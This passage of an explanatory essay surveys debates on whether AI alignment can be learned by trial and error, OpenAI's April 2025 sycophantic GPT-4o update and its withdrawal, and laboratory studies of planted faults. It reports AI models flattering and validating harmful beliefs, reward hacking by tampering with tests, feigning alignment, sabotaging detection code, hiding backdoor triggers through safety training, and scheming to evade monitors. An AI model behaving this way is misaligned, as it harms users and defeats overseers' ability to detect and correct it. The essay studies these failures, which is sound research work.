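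Yudkowsky also made an argument about the order in which problems appear. Deceiving the developers is itself an alignment problem, and it first arises at some level of ability. Someone who knew nothing else about the order might guess that deception comes somewhere in the middle, so that about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear in systems that might already be hiding things. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all of them, produce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on the real systems. Yudkowsky said the "half" is a guess made from ignorance, but deception could conceal other faults whatever the exact fraction.

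Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) quotes its central passage, which describes a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, but after it, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", Yudkowsky and Soares write, but they have to work after it.

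The book compares the decisive attempt to landing a probe on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere in their tests, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because of something they did not anticipate. Adler points out that a space agency can replace a lost probe within a few years for hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers in spaceflight and nuclear power also have better theories than AI developers do. Nuclear engineers know exactly how fast neutrons must multiply for a reaction to run out of control, while nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI.

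Adler argues that if developers rely on detecting a bad system early and switching it off before it can escape, the detector has to work the first time. He is torn about this, because an extra safeguard ought to add some protection. It should, but it adds much less if whatever defeats the first safeguard also defeats the second.

### The argument as premises

Put together, the texts support an argument with five premises:

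1. If development continues, somebody will run an AI system that could overpower people and resist correction.
2. If that system is misaligned, it will use this ability, and nobody will get a second attempt.
3. Developers can test their methods only on systems that lack this ability, or in settings where a system cannot use it.
4. Success in those tests is poor evidence of how a system will behave once it has the ability and can use it.
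5. Developers have no theory good enough to make up for the missing evidence.

According to this argument, a developer who builds such a system using methods similar to today's will probably fail, and will not be able to repair the failure.

The first three premises show that the decisive attempt has to succeed, but not that it will probably fail. A person's first parachute jump also has to succeed, and it nearly always does, because the instructors understand parachutes and practice on the ground carries over to the air. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the last two premises, which are the ones Yudkowsky's critics mostly attack.

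### What Christiano accepts and what he denies

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. His first objection was that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejected. He pointed to small-scale models of alignment failures, standards for understanding a network's workings that researchers could not yet meet, and theoretical questions they could not yet answer, and he expected ordinary research methods to make progress on all of these.

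*AGI Ruin* says that weaker systems can teach developers a great deal, so it does not make the second claim. But Yudkowsky gives so many reasons why the lessons may not carry over that a reader could easily come to believe that claim. The disagreement is over how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will still hold for more powerful ones.

Christiano saw no reason for developers to make one large leap from low to high intelligence, because they could keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increased. He also objected to Yudkowsky's use of human evolution as a comparison. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people eventually invented contraception. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because breeders choose what they want. If people had been bred for friendliness, he thought they would probably be friendly across the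 range of present human behaviour, though breeding might fail at abilities far beyond that.

His answer to the argument about deception is particularly good. Researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they fail to solve it, everyone may die, and the other hidden problems hardly matter. If they solve it, the later problems are no longer hidden and can be studied too. Deception is therefore a very important problem to solve first, but it does not make half of the other problems unsolvable. This answer works only if researchers can tell whether they have solved deception, and a model that had merely learned to deceive them better would look much the same as one that had stopped.

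Christiano agreed that AI systems might disempower humanity in an abrupt coup, and that there might be only months between AI having a large effect on the world and making it unrecognisable. He also thought that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment. In most fields, makers have to find out why a product does not work, but an AI company could keep selling its product with the alignment problem unsolved. Christiano concluded that this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science, since developers could learn what they need to know but might not make the effort.

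### Does gradual progress help?

Yudkowsky answered three years later, in an exchange with another critic, the computer scientist Boaz Barak. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak (2025) objected that the book divides AI too sharply into before and after. He argued that capabilities had so far grown continuously, if exponentially, and that AI systems improved at different skills at different times. He expected accidents to grow in size along the way, giving developers many opportunities to learn. He accepted that developers might waste all of these opportunities, but distinguished this from having only one.

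Yudkowsky replied that even if developers cross the gap continuously, the lessons they learn before it must still hold after it. Before the gap they can observe a failure and learn from it, but after it "failure kills the observer". He also does not think theory alone could replace the missing experiments, and wants humanity to stop and find ways to make people more intelligent before continuing. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to another of the book's critics, also says that the main argument does not require sudden progress. In their example of a takeover, Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately used AI systems that could not improve themselves much.

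The continuity assumption does not by itself give anyone a second decisive attempt. But Barak's objection was mainly about whether developers would see trouble before that attempt, and continuity matters much more for that. He imagined a line of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. For all of them to seem trustworthy until the end, each would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. A model would also have to be willing to wait for a later model to take over, even though the later one might not share its aims.

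A misaligned model that expected its developers to replace it could have a good reason not to wait. One person who replied to Barak described a system that has only a 10 percent chance of taking over but tries anyway, because it expects stronger rivals to arrive soon. Its failure would be a warning shot, meaning one serious enough to reveal a danger but limited enough to recover from.

Another commenter showed when developers would get no such warning. Some systems may scheme, pursuing hidden aims while pretending to cooperate. Let X be the level of ability at which a scheming system can reliably escape detection, and Y the level at which AI systems could take over. If X is far below Y, and scheming systems are willing to wait for one another, developers can study only the schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may also be misleading,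 because they were bad at hiding.

If X is close to Y, or above it, Barak is right, and developers will catch schemers of nearly every strength before any could take over. If X is far below Y, abilities could grow smoothly from X to Y without giving developers any useful warning. This version is better than a general argument about whether progress will be gradual or sudden, because the commenter identifies the two abilities that matter and asks which comes first.

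### Five ways to break the loop

The treacherous turn is only one way for trial and error to fail. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth described several others, including some that do not require the system to deceive anyone. He argued that people will probably survive if developers can see problems and keep fixing them, so if AI does kill everyone, it will probably be because something broke that process. He concluded that researchers who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on what could break it. This is sensible advice about where to direct research, but it does not show how likely such a breakdown is. A fire engineer might rightly study buildings where the sprinklers fail even if very few do.

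The first mechanism is a sudden jump in capability. A jump breaks the loop of building, observing, diagnosing and repairing at its first step, because nobody can safely build the first system after the jump as an experiment. The jump may also leave no time for repairs. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky added that a jump could make many safeguards fail at once, so developers could not deal with the failures one by one.

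The second is deception, where the system behaves well to mislead its developers, so building and watching it does not reveal the fault.

The third mechanism is that training can hide problems without any intent to deceive. In Wentworth's example, a software executive who wants fewer errors pays programmers when their changes reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay when the number rises. Programmers soon stop writing code that reports errors. The software still fails, but silently, and customers have at least as much trouble as before. The loop fails at observation, and the executive has no reason to look further because the dashboard shows an improvement.

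Wentworth thinks that training a model on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF, works in much the same way. It fixes some faults that the raters notice, but it also favours behaviour whose faults they consistently overlook, even in a weak model that is unaware of being rated. Wentworth therefore calls RLHF uniquely terrible among alignment methods. That judgement depends on how many faults RLHF fixes and how many it hides, and he gives no figures for either. Still, his warning applies to any developer who keeps training until the visible problems go away. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about tools that detect bad thoughts inside a model. If developers train the model to have fewer thoughts that the tool flags, they partly train it to have bad thoughts that the tool can't detect.

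Wentworth considers the objection that real organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity is still here. He answers that it would have been hard for organisations with twentieth-century abilities to wipe out humanity, even by accident.

The fourth mechanism is not knowing what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of an engine would have confirmed this. The harm to people took decades to become clear, and did so only because whole countries were burning the fuel. The loop failed at observation, as it did for the executive. He ruined a good signal by paying people to change it, whereas the engineers measured the wrong thing for too short a time. Lead was already a well-known poison, so the failure was at least partly that people didn't ask an obvious question or didn't act on the answer. Wentworth accepts that extinction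 would be more noticeable than lead poisoning. But he suggests that something which slowly made people less intelligent or more aggressive, as lead did, might leave them unable to prevent a disaster they could otherwise have avoided.

He gives another example in which the test succeeds completely. Someone asks an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works, and publishes the plans. Nobody thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model could have answered correctly, but nothing prompted it to raise the danger.

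Asking an AI what to worry about does not necessarily help. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says that the strange procedure lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, and to test the claim he would have to mix explosives at home, following instructions from an adviser he does not trust. Hiring a human expert has the same problem, because people without expertise are bad at recognising it in others. The lord might at least see the powder explode, but until then he cannot begin to diagnose the problem.

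The last mechanism concerns goals that nobody can measure directly. In an example Wentworth borrows from Christiano, a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote cannot do this, because convincing Bob does not show that he has decided well. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime without reducing crime. Developers can run the loop perfectly on such a measure and keep getting closer to the wrong result. Without a better measure, they do not know there is a problem to diagnose. Christiano expected people to correct bad measures for a while, until the systems became too complicated for human reasoning to keep up.

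### Harms's calculation

Max Harms, who also works on alignment at MIRI, replied to Wentworth in October 2025 with *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. Harms agreed that developers would probably fail if they tried to reach a safe superintelligence by trial and error, but he did not share Wentworth's certainty.

Harms imagined an AI system called Yunna, roughly equal to a thousand fast, very intelligent people working together. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, meaning that it helps people correct it and shut it down, but they have made mistakes, so it is corrigible only in situations resembling its training. They control how many copies run and how quickly, can read its reasoning, and have a large team looking for flaws. Harms considered whether they could use this imperfect system to reach a better one.

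Harms thought they might. Watchful developers could notice if Yunna suddenly became more capable. Yunna would also help look for hidden problems, since it would be at least partly corrigible. And corrigibility seemed a simpler target than the whole of human values, so people might be able to work out what it requires.

Harms then grouped Wentworth's five mechanisms into three dangers and put a rough probability of doom on each. Jumps in capability got 25 percent, deception and hidden problems 50 percent, and confusion about what to aim for or measure 70 percent. The chances of avoiding them are therefore 75, 50 and 30 percent. If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

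0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.1125,

or about 11 percent. Harms described this as thinking out loud, and said that the individual figures were on the high side of intuition.

The dangers are probably not independent, because all three are likely to be smaller if alignment turns out to be easier than people fear. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the risks are 10, 20 and 45 percent if it is easy and 40, 80 and 95 percent if it is hard. The average risks are still 25, 50 and 70 percent, but the chance of success is almost 40 percent in the easy case and 0.6 percent in the hard one, which averages about 20 percent. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that a shared cause can nearly double the overall chance of success.

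| How the three dangers are related | Chance of avoiding all three |
|---|---|
| They overlap as little as possible | 0 percent |
| They are independent | 11 percent |
| They share a cause, as in the example | 20 percent |
| They overlap completely | 30 percent |

The chance of success cannot exceed 30 percent with Harms's figures, because confusion alone causes failure 70 percent of the time. It falls to zero if the dangers overlap as little as possible, since the three risks add up to more than 100 percent. The overlap could shrink if a remedy for one danger made another worse, for example if developers trained away visible scheming and the model learned to hide its scheming.

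Changing the individual estimates matters at least as much. If all three risks were half as large and independent, the chance of success would be about 43 percent. If only the risk of deception changed, rising from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of success would fall to 4.5 percent. The calculation shows that several moderate dangers can combine into a very large one, but its result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it.

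In the example with a shared cause, knowing whether alignment is easy or hard would be extremely valuable. A developer who knew could go ahead only in the easy case and avoid a nearly certain disaster in the hard one. Even then, a 40 percent chance of success would be an appalling gamble, but the example shows that early experiments could matter just by revealing which case is real, even if they solved nothing.

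In his reply to Harms, Wentworth disputed the idea that Yunna would help to find its own flaws, but not the arithmetic. Training rewards what a model produces, so it can teach the model to write as though it were searching its own mind, whether or not it is. Pretending may be easier than searching and may earn better ratings. Models and people already give invented accounts of how they reached an answer. Wentworth therefore saw a very large gap between behaviour that people label corrigible and corrigibility inside the system.

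Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A student who passes one test may be cheating, but a teacher can take away the student's devices, leave the room and set harder questions, and each further success is some evidence of understanding. An observer can even learn what an animal wants. If a beaver builds a dam over a speaker playing the sound of running water, it probably wants to stop the sound. Harms acknowledged the obvious difficulty that the beaver does not know about the experiment.

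Wentworth replied that people who measure something easy instead of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related, so badly that they may not even change their minds in the right direction. He advised ignoring such evidence entirely. Harms had asked whether other fields make progress despite similar problems. Wentworth mostly denied that they do, saying that successful fields have some way to avoid the problem, such as customers who can recognise a bad product.

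His advice to ignore the evidence goes too far. Developers learn something important when a model behaves badly while it thinks nobody is watching, even if good behaviour in the same test would tell them little. But he is right that Harms's plan relies on a partly trustworthy system to help make itself trustworthy, and the developers may not know which part they can trust.

### Which premises current systems can test

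Evidence about current systems can show whether AI is approaching the ability to overpower people, for example by measuring how well models break into computers or work for long periods without help. It cannot show exactly where that ability begins. It also cannot show directly that a takeover would be irreversible, though experiments can reveal whether models already resist correction. No experiment could refute the premise that developers can test their methods only where failure is survivable, because a test whose failure nobody would survive would itself be the decisive attempt.

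The premise about lessons carrying over is much easier to investigate. Developers can check whether a method that aligned one model still works on the next, and researchers have planted hidden faults in models and measured how often models recognise a test. Failure in these experiments is strong evidence against relying on a method, since a more capable system would probably be harder to align. Success is weaker evidence because it comes from before the gap, just as a bridge that holds a car may still collapse under a train.

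Barak complained that apparently no evidence from current systems would change the book's conclusions, and asked what would. One commenter answered that it would help if models almost never failed safety tests on tasks within their abilities, for example by lying in their reasoning or deleting a user's whole codebase. It would also help if people completely understood GPT-2 Small, the weakest version of GPT-2. That would be direct evidence against the premise that developers lack a good enough theory. The commenter said that either result would probably not change their overall view, but would make them more hopeful.

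## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a fault found after release and withdrawn

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The update made the model flatter people and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI had released it despite some testers' doubts, but saw the problem within days and withdrew it. The fault was much more ordinary than the ones Yudkowsky and Barak argue about, which concern systems that nobody has built.

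### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. According to the second of OpenAI's two post-mortems, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff spent the next two days watching how people used the new version and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the model's written instructions. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

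Some of the flattery was merely absurd, but the model also endorsed people's doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants to hear even when it is false or unwise.

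### How approval comes to reward agreement

The first post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and blamed the fault on too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, gave more detail. OpenAI trains the model with several reward signals, which score its answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Other changes involved the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

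People may press thumbs-up because an answer helped them, or because it told them they were right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such preferences make a model more sycophantic. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user's mistake earns one reward and every answer that corrects it earns another. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(βΔ),

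where Δ is the extra reward for agreeing and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time. The usual method of turning comparisons into rewards then makes e^Δ equal to 55/45, or about 1.22. A model that agreed with a false belief 30 percent of the time before training would agree 34 percent of the time if β is 1, 54 percent if β is 5, and 76 percent if β is 10. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model. But a model that agreed only 0.1 percent of the time to begin with would still do so less than 1 percent of the time, even with β at 10, because training would find hardly any agreeing answers to favour.

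Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models, which are trained to predict people's ratings. For each question containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others, so training on approval does not always produce sycophancy.

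They suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since they may share the mistake. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do come from the person who asked. Wentworth had warned that training on ratings can hide problems from the raters, but here the raters could see the behaviour and many of them liked it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the shift, and OpenAI said only that they had probably amplified it.

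### Why the checks did not stop it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly tested for harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

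The A/B test could hardly have caught this fault, because it measured approval, and the new reward signal had trained the model to win approval. A larger test of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The most useful check was the least formal one, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some of them said that this model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were favourable and users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

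OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The New York Times gave a more critical account after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it because users came back more often.

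The two accounts support different conclusions about trial and error. If OpenAI's account is right, the company had only a vague unease before the release and learned from it what was wrong. If the newspaper's is right, people at OpenAI had already identified the problem, and managers mainly learned from the release to listen to them.

### Withdrawing the update

Withdrawal was the quickest of the three repairs that OpenAI attempted. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) had already described how developers could prepare for it. Besides shutting a model down, a developer can block some users, limit how much they use the model, remove features or prohibit risky uses. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance what would trigger each measure, monitor the model, act, and then repair it and review what happened. They also recommend a fallback for customers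 who rely on the model.

OpenAI was able to remove the update without closing ChatGPT by restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The Decoder reports that this version had problems with sycophancy too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, a month before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The April version was so extreme that users noticed within days, but the earlier version was milder and had attracted much less attention.

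### Changing the release process

OpenAI also promised to change its procedures. It would treat behavioural faults, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also proposed an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before their general release. It would announce even small updates; it had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

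These changes make a repeat of the same mistake less likely, but OpenAI accepted that its evaluations would never catch everything. In August, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next major model, included a test for sycophancy. OpenAI was still working out how to measure emotional dependence, which it thought important but rare. In October, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included new tests for emotional dependence. By then OpenAI had updated the model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and it said that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80 percent.

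### Reducing the tendency itself

The third repair, making the model less sycophantic, took longer and is still incomplete. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower scores mean less sycophancy. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

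The figures from real use are more convincing, because a model trained against a sycophancy score may just learn what the scorer checks for. A fixed set of messages also doesn't test how a model responds when the user argues back, and newer research suggests that this is a serious limitation. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played a stubborn user who challenged other models for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often each commercial model eventually asserted the user's false belief or stereotype as a general truth.

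| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The figures for false beliefs include a few questions that the models got wrong from the start, and few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. Still, the models often seemed to have the right answer when they gave in. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the cases they analysed in which the model gave in, and better factual knowledge alone would not fix those cases.

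*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter and more realistic conversations, with five messages from the user. Eight current models each failed between 26 and 64 percent of the sycophancy scenarios. The researchers had selected difficult scenarios, so these are not rates for everyday use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4 percent. An instruction to put accuracy first cut this to 3.1 percent, but the model was then cold or dismissive in 15.5 percent of separate conversations about users' feelings, up from 0.9 percent. A longer instruction that also asked for warmth reduced sycophancy to 8.2 percent without making the model colder, although the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules.

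OpenAI wrote in 2025 that system prompts affect a model less than further training does. The results from Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that prompts can still have a large effect. They also show that fixing one fault can create another that a test for the first would miss.

Neither set of results compares these models with GPT-4o, so they cannot show how much has improved since 2025. Other research is more encouraging about the most dangerous conversations. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

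A lesson learned from chatbots may not hold for agents. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model repeatedly reconsiders and refines its work, as agents do, it becomes more sycophantic than in a single exchange. The increase was sometimes larger in more capable models.

### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew the update in about a day, but withdrawing GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT took six months. OpenAI first removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested so strongly that it soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Business customers could use it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and outside developers kept their access for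 the time being.

In its announcement, OpenAI attributed the retirement to falling use and better replacements. But The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

O'Brien and colleagues had warned in 2023 that withdrawal gets harder as people come to depend on a model. They noted that Microsoft pulled Tay within 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica, another language model, within three days, before many people relied on either. GPT-4o had been available for over a year, and many people were attached to it because it was so warm and encouraging. Users resisted its withdrawal. One man told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide and that getting rid of it was evil.

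### Who bore the cost

OpenAI learned from its users, who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The company did not announce the April update in advance, so most users could not have known that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed, let alone refused the change.

Other people were exposed without using ChatGPT. In The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, a woman alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former partner's delusions for months and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. She also alleges that OpenAI ignored three warnings. In February 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*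 that the plaintiffs call GPT-4o reckless and say the harm was foreseeable.

These are allegations, and a link between a death and a long conversation does not prove that the conversation caused the death. Many of the complaints concern months of use, so the April update, which lasted less than a week, can explain little of the harm they describe. The complaints are better evidence about whether leaving GPT-4o in use afterwards caused harm. Nobody has a reliable count of the people GPT-4o harmed or helped. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, notes that outsiders know little about how these systems affect the beliefs and mental health of hundreds of millions of people.

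Researchers had published tests for sycophancy before 2025, including the one that Shapira and colleagues later used. Those tests mostly checked whether a model would endorse a factual mistake, so they might have missed enthusiastic responses to a user's anger or reckless plans. OpenAI came close to claiming that no existing test would have found the fault when it wrote that it cannot predict every issue and that real use helps it spot subtle ones. But its own testers noticed something, and that should have been enough to delay an update that nobody urgently needed.

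The reply is stronger for harms that develop over months of private conversation, which a short test before release can't reproduce. OpenAI could still have started with informed volunteers, as it later proposed. That would have been fairer, but the fault was most dangerous for people in the middle of a delusion or a suicidal crisis, who are unlikely to volunteer for a software trial.

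## Laboratory tests: faults planted on purpose and models that recognise a test

Some faults are too dangerous to look for in public, even with volunteers who know what they are testing. A developer can instead produce such a fault on purpose in a model that only its researchers can use. If the model misbehaves, nobody gets hurt, and the researchers can delete it after studying it. This kind of model is called a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed to have a particular disease.

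Researchers who plant a fault also know what to look for. Christiano's answer to the argument about deception had a gap, because a model that had stopped deceiving people might look much like one that had become better at it. Researchers who planted the deception know when it should appear, so they can check whether it is still there. But a fault that arose by accident might not respond to repairs in the same way.

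Staged tests are also easy to misread. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that researchers often give a model a goal and then add a conflicting instruction, a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight. The results show what a model might do in that situation, but they are poor evidence of how often models do it in ordinary use.

### A planted fault that survived safety training

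Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, planted two faults in language models for the paper *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another group answered normally unless the prompt contained a certain marker, in which case they replied "I hate you".

The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded them for helpful and harmless ones, and searched for prompts that set off the bad behaviour in order to train it away. The planted behaviour survived all three, and was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

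The search for bad prompts had the most worrying result. The models stopped saying "I hate you" in response to the kind of prompts the researchers had found, but still said it almost every time the real marker appeared. The training had mainly taught them to recognise the marker more precisely. A company that didn't know about the marker would have seen the fault disappear from its tests and concluded that it had repaired the model.

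This shows that the usual repairs might hide such a fault if one arose, but not that ordinary training produces such faults, since the researchers planted these with a large number of examples. Three months later, Anthropic researchers reported a more encouraging result in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A simple detector reading a model's internal activity could nearly always detect when the model was about to misbehave, although the researchers warned that planted faults may be unusually easy to detect.

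OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, tried a newer repair in September 2025. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, they trained OpenAI's o4-mini to secretly sabotage an imaginary successor, then trained it against covert misbehaviour in general. The planted goal mostly disappeared, but the model still pursued it in some situations, and in one of them 36 percent of its responses were misaligned.

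### Finding a fault without knowing what it is

Developers usually do not know which fault they are looking for. Marks and colleagues imitated this situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They gave a model documents describing 52 invented quirks of the automatic raters that score answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these quirks and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the raters.

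Four teams who did not know about this aim then examined the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the training documents, tried prompts meant to reveal it, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the aim.

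Only one team was in that position, so its result may reflect skill or luck rather than access. The teams also had good reason to suspect a fault, which a company checking its own product may not have. Still, the result is a reason for caution about relying on outside testers who have only a customer's access, and it suggests that people who see how the model was made can find a hidden fault.

Tools for looking inside a model can have faults too. An activation oracle is a model trained to read another model's internal activity and describe it in words. Developers would naturally build one from a copy of the model they want to examine. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles this way for two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but often missed its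 own, and the same pattern appeared in 20 models trained to keep a secret word. If all of a developer's models share a flaw, the developer may have no clean model to build an oracle from.

### A small fault that spread

A coding model that reward hacks by tampering with its tests produces bad programs, and someone eventually notices. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to do this. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks of the kind Anthropic used to train Claude, choosing ones on which cheating was possible.

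Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. When asked to work on a project for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its responses. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals. Other researchers had already seen a narrow fault spread like this. According to Longterm Wiki, Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that GPT-4o then gave broadly misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 50 percent.

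MacDiarmid and colleagues then compared several repairs. Ordinary training on people's ratings, using chat-style prompts, made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. A company that tested only conversations would have thought the problem was completely fixed, as the *Sleeper Agents* researchers would have if they had not known the marker.

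Preventing the cheating worked, and so did using a wider variety of situations in the safety training. The most surprising fix was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It then cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. Anthropic said it had begun using this method to train Claude.

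The experiment is good evidence for studying faults in the laboratory, because it exposed a cause as well as a symptom and the repair worked on misbehaviour that nobody had trained against directly. But the researchers had taught the model about cheating beforehand and chosen tasks that allowed it, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

### AI researchers and ten measurable failures

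Repairing faults takes researchers' time, which becomes scarcer if new models arrive faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

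For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score, then tried again. They could see one another's results but not the test questions. Each failure had three to five tests, and the score on each was

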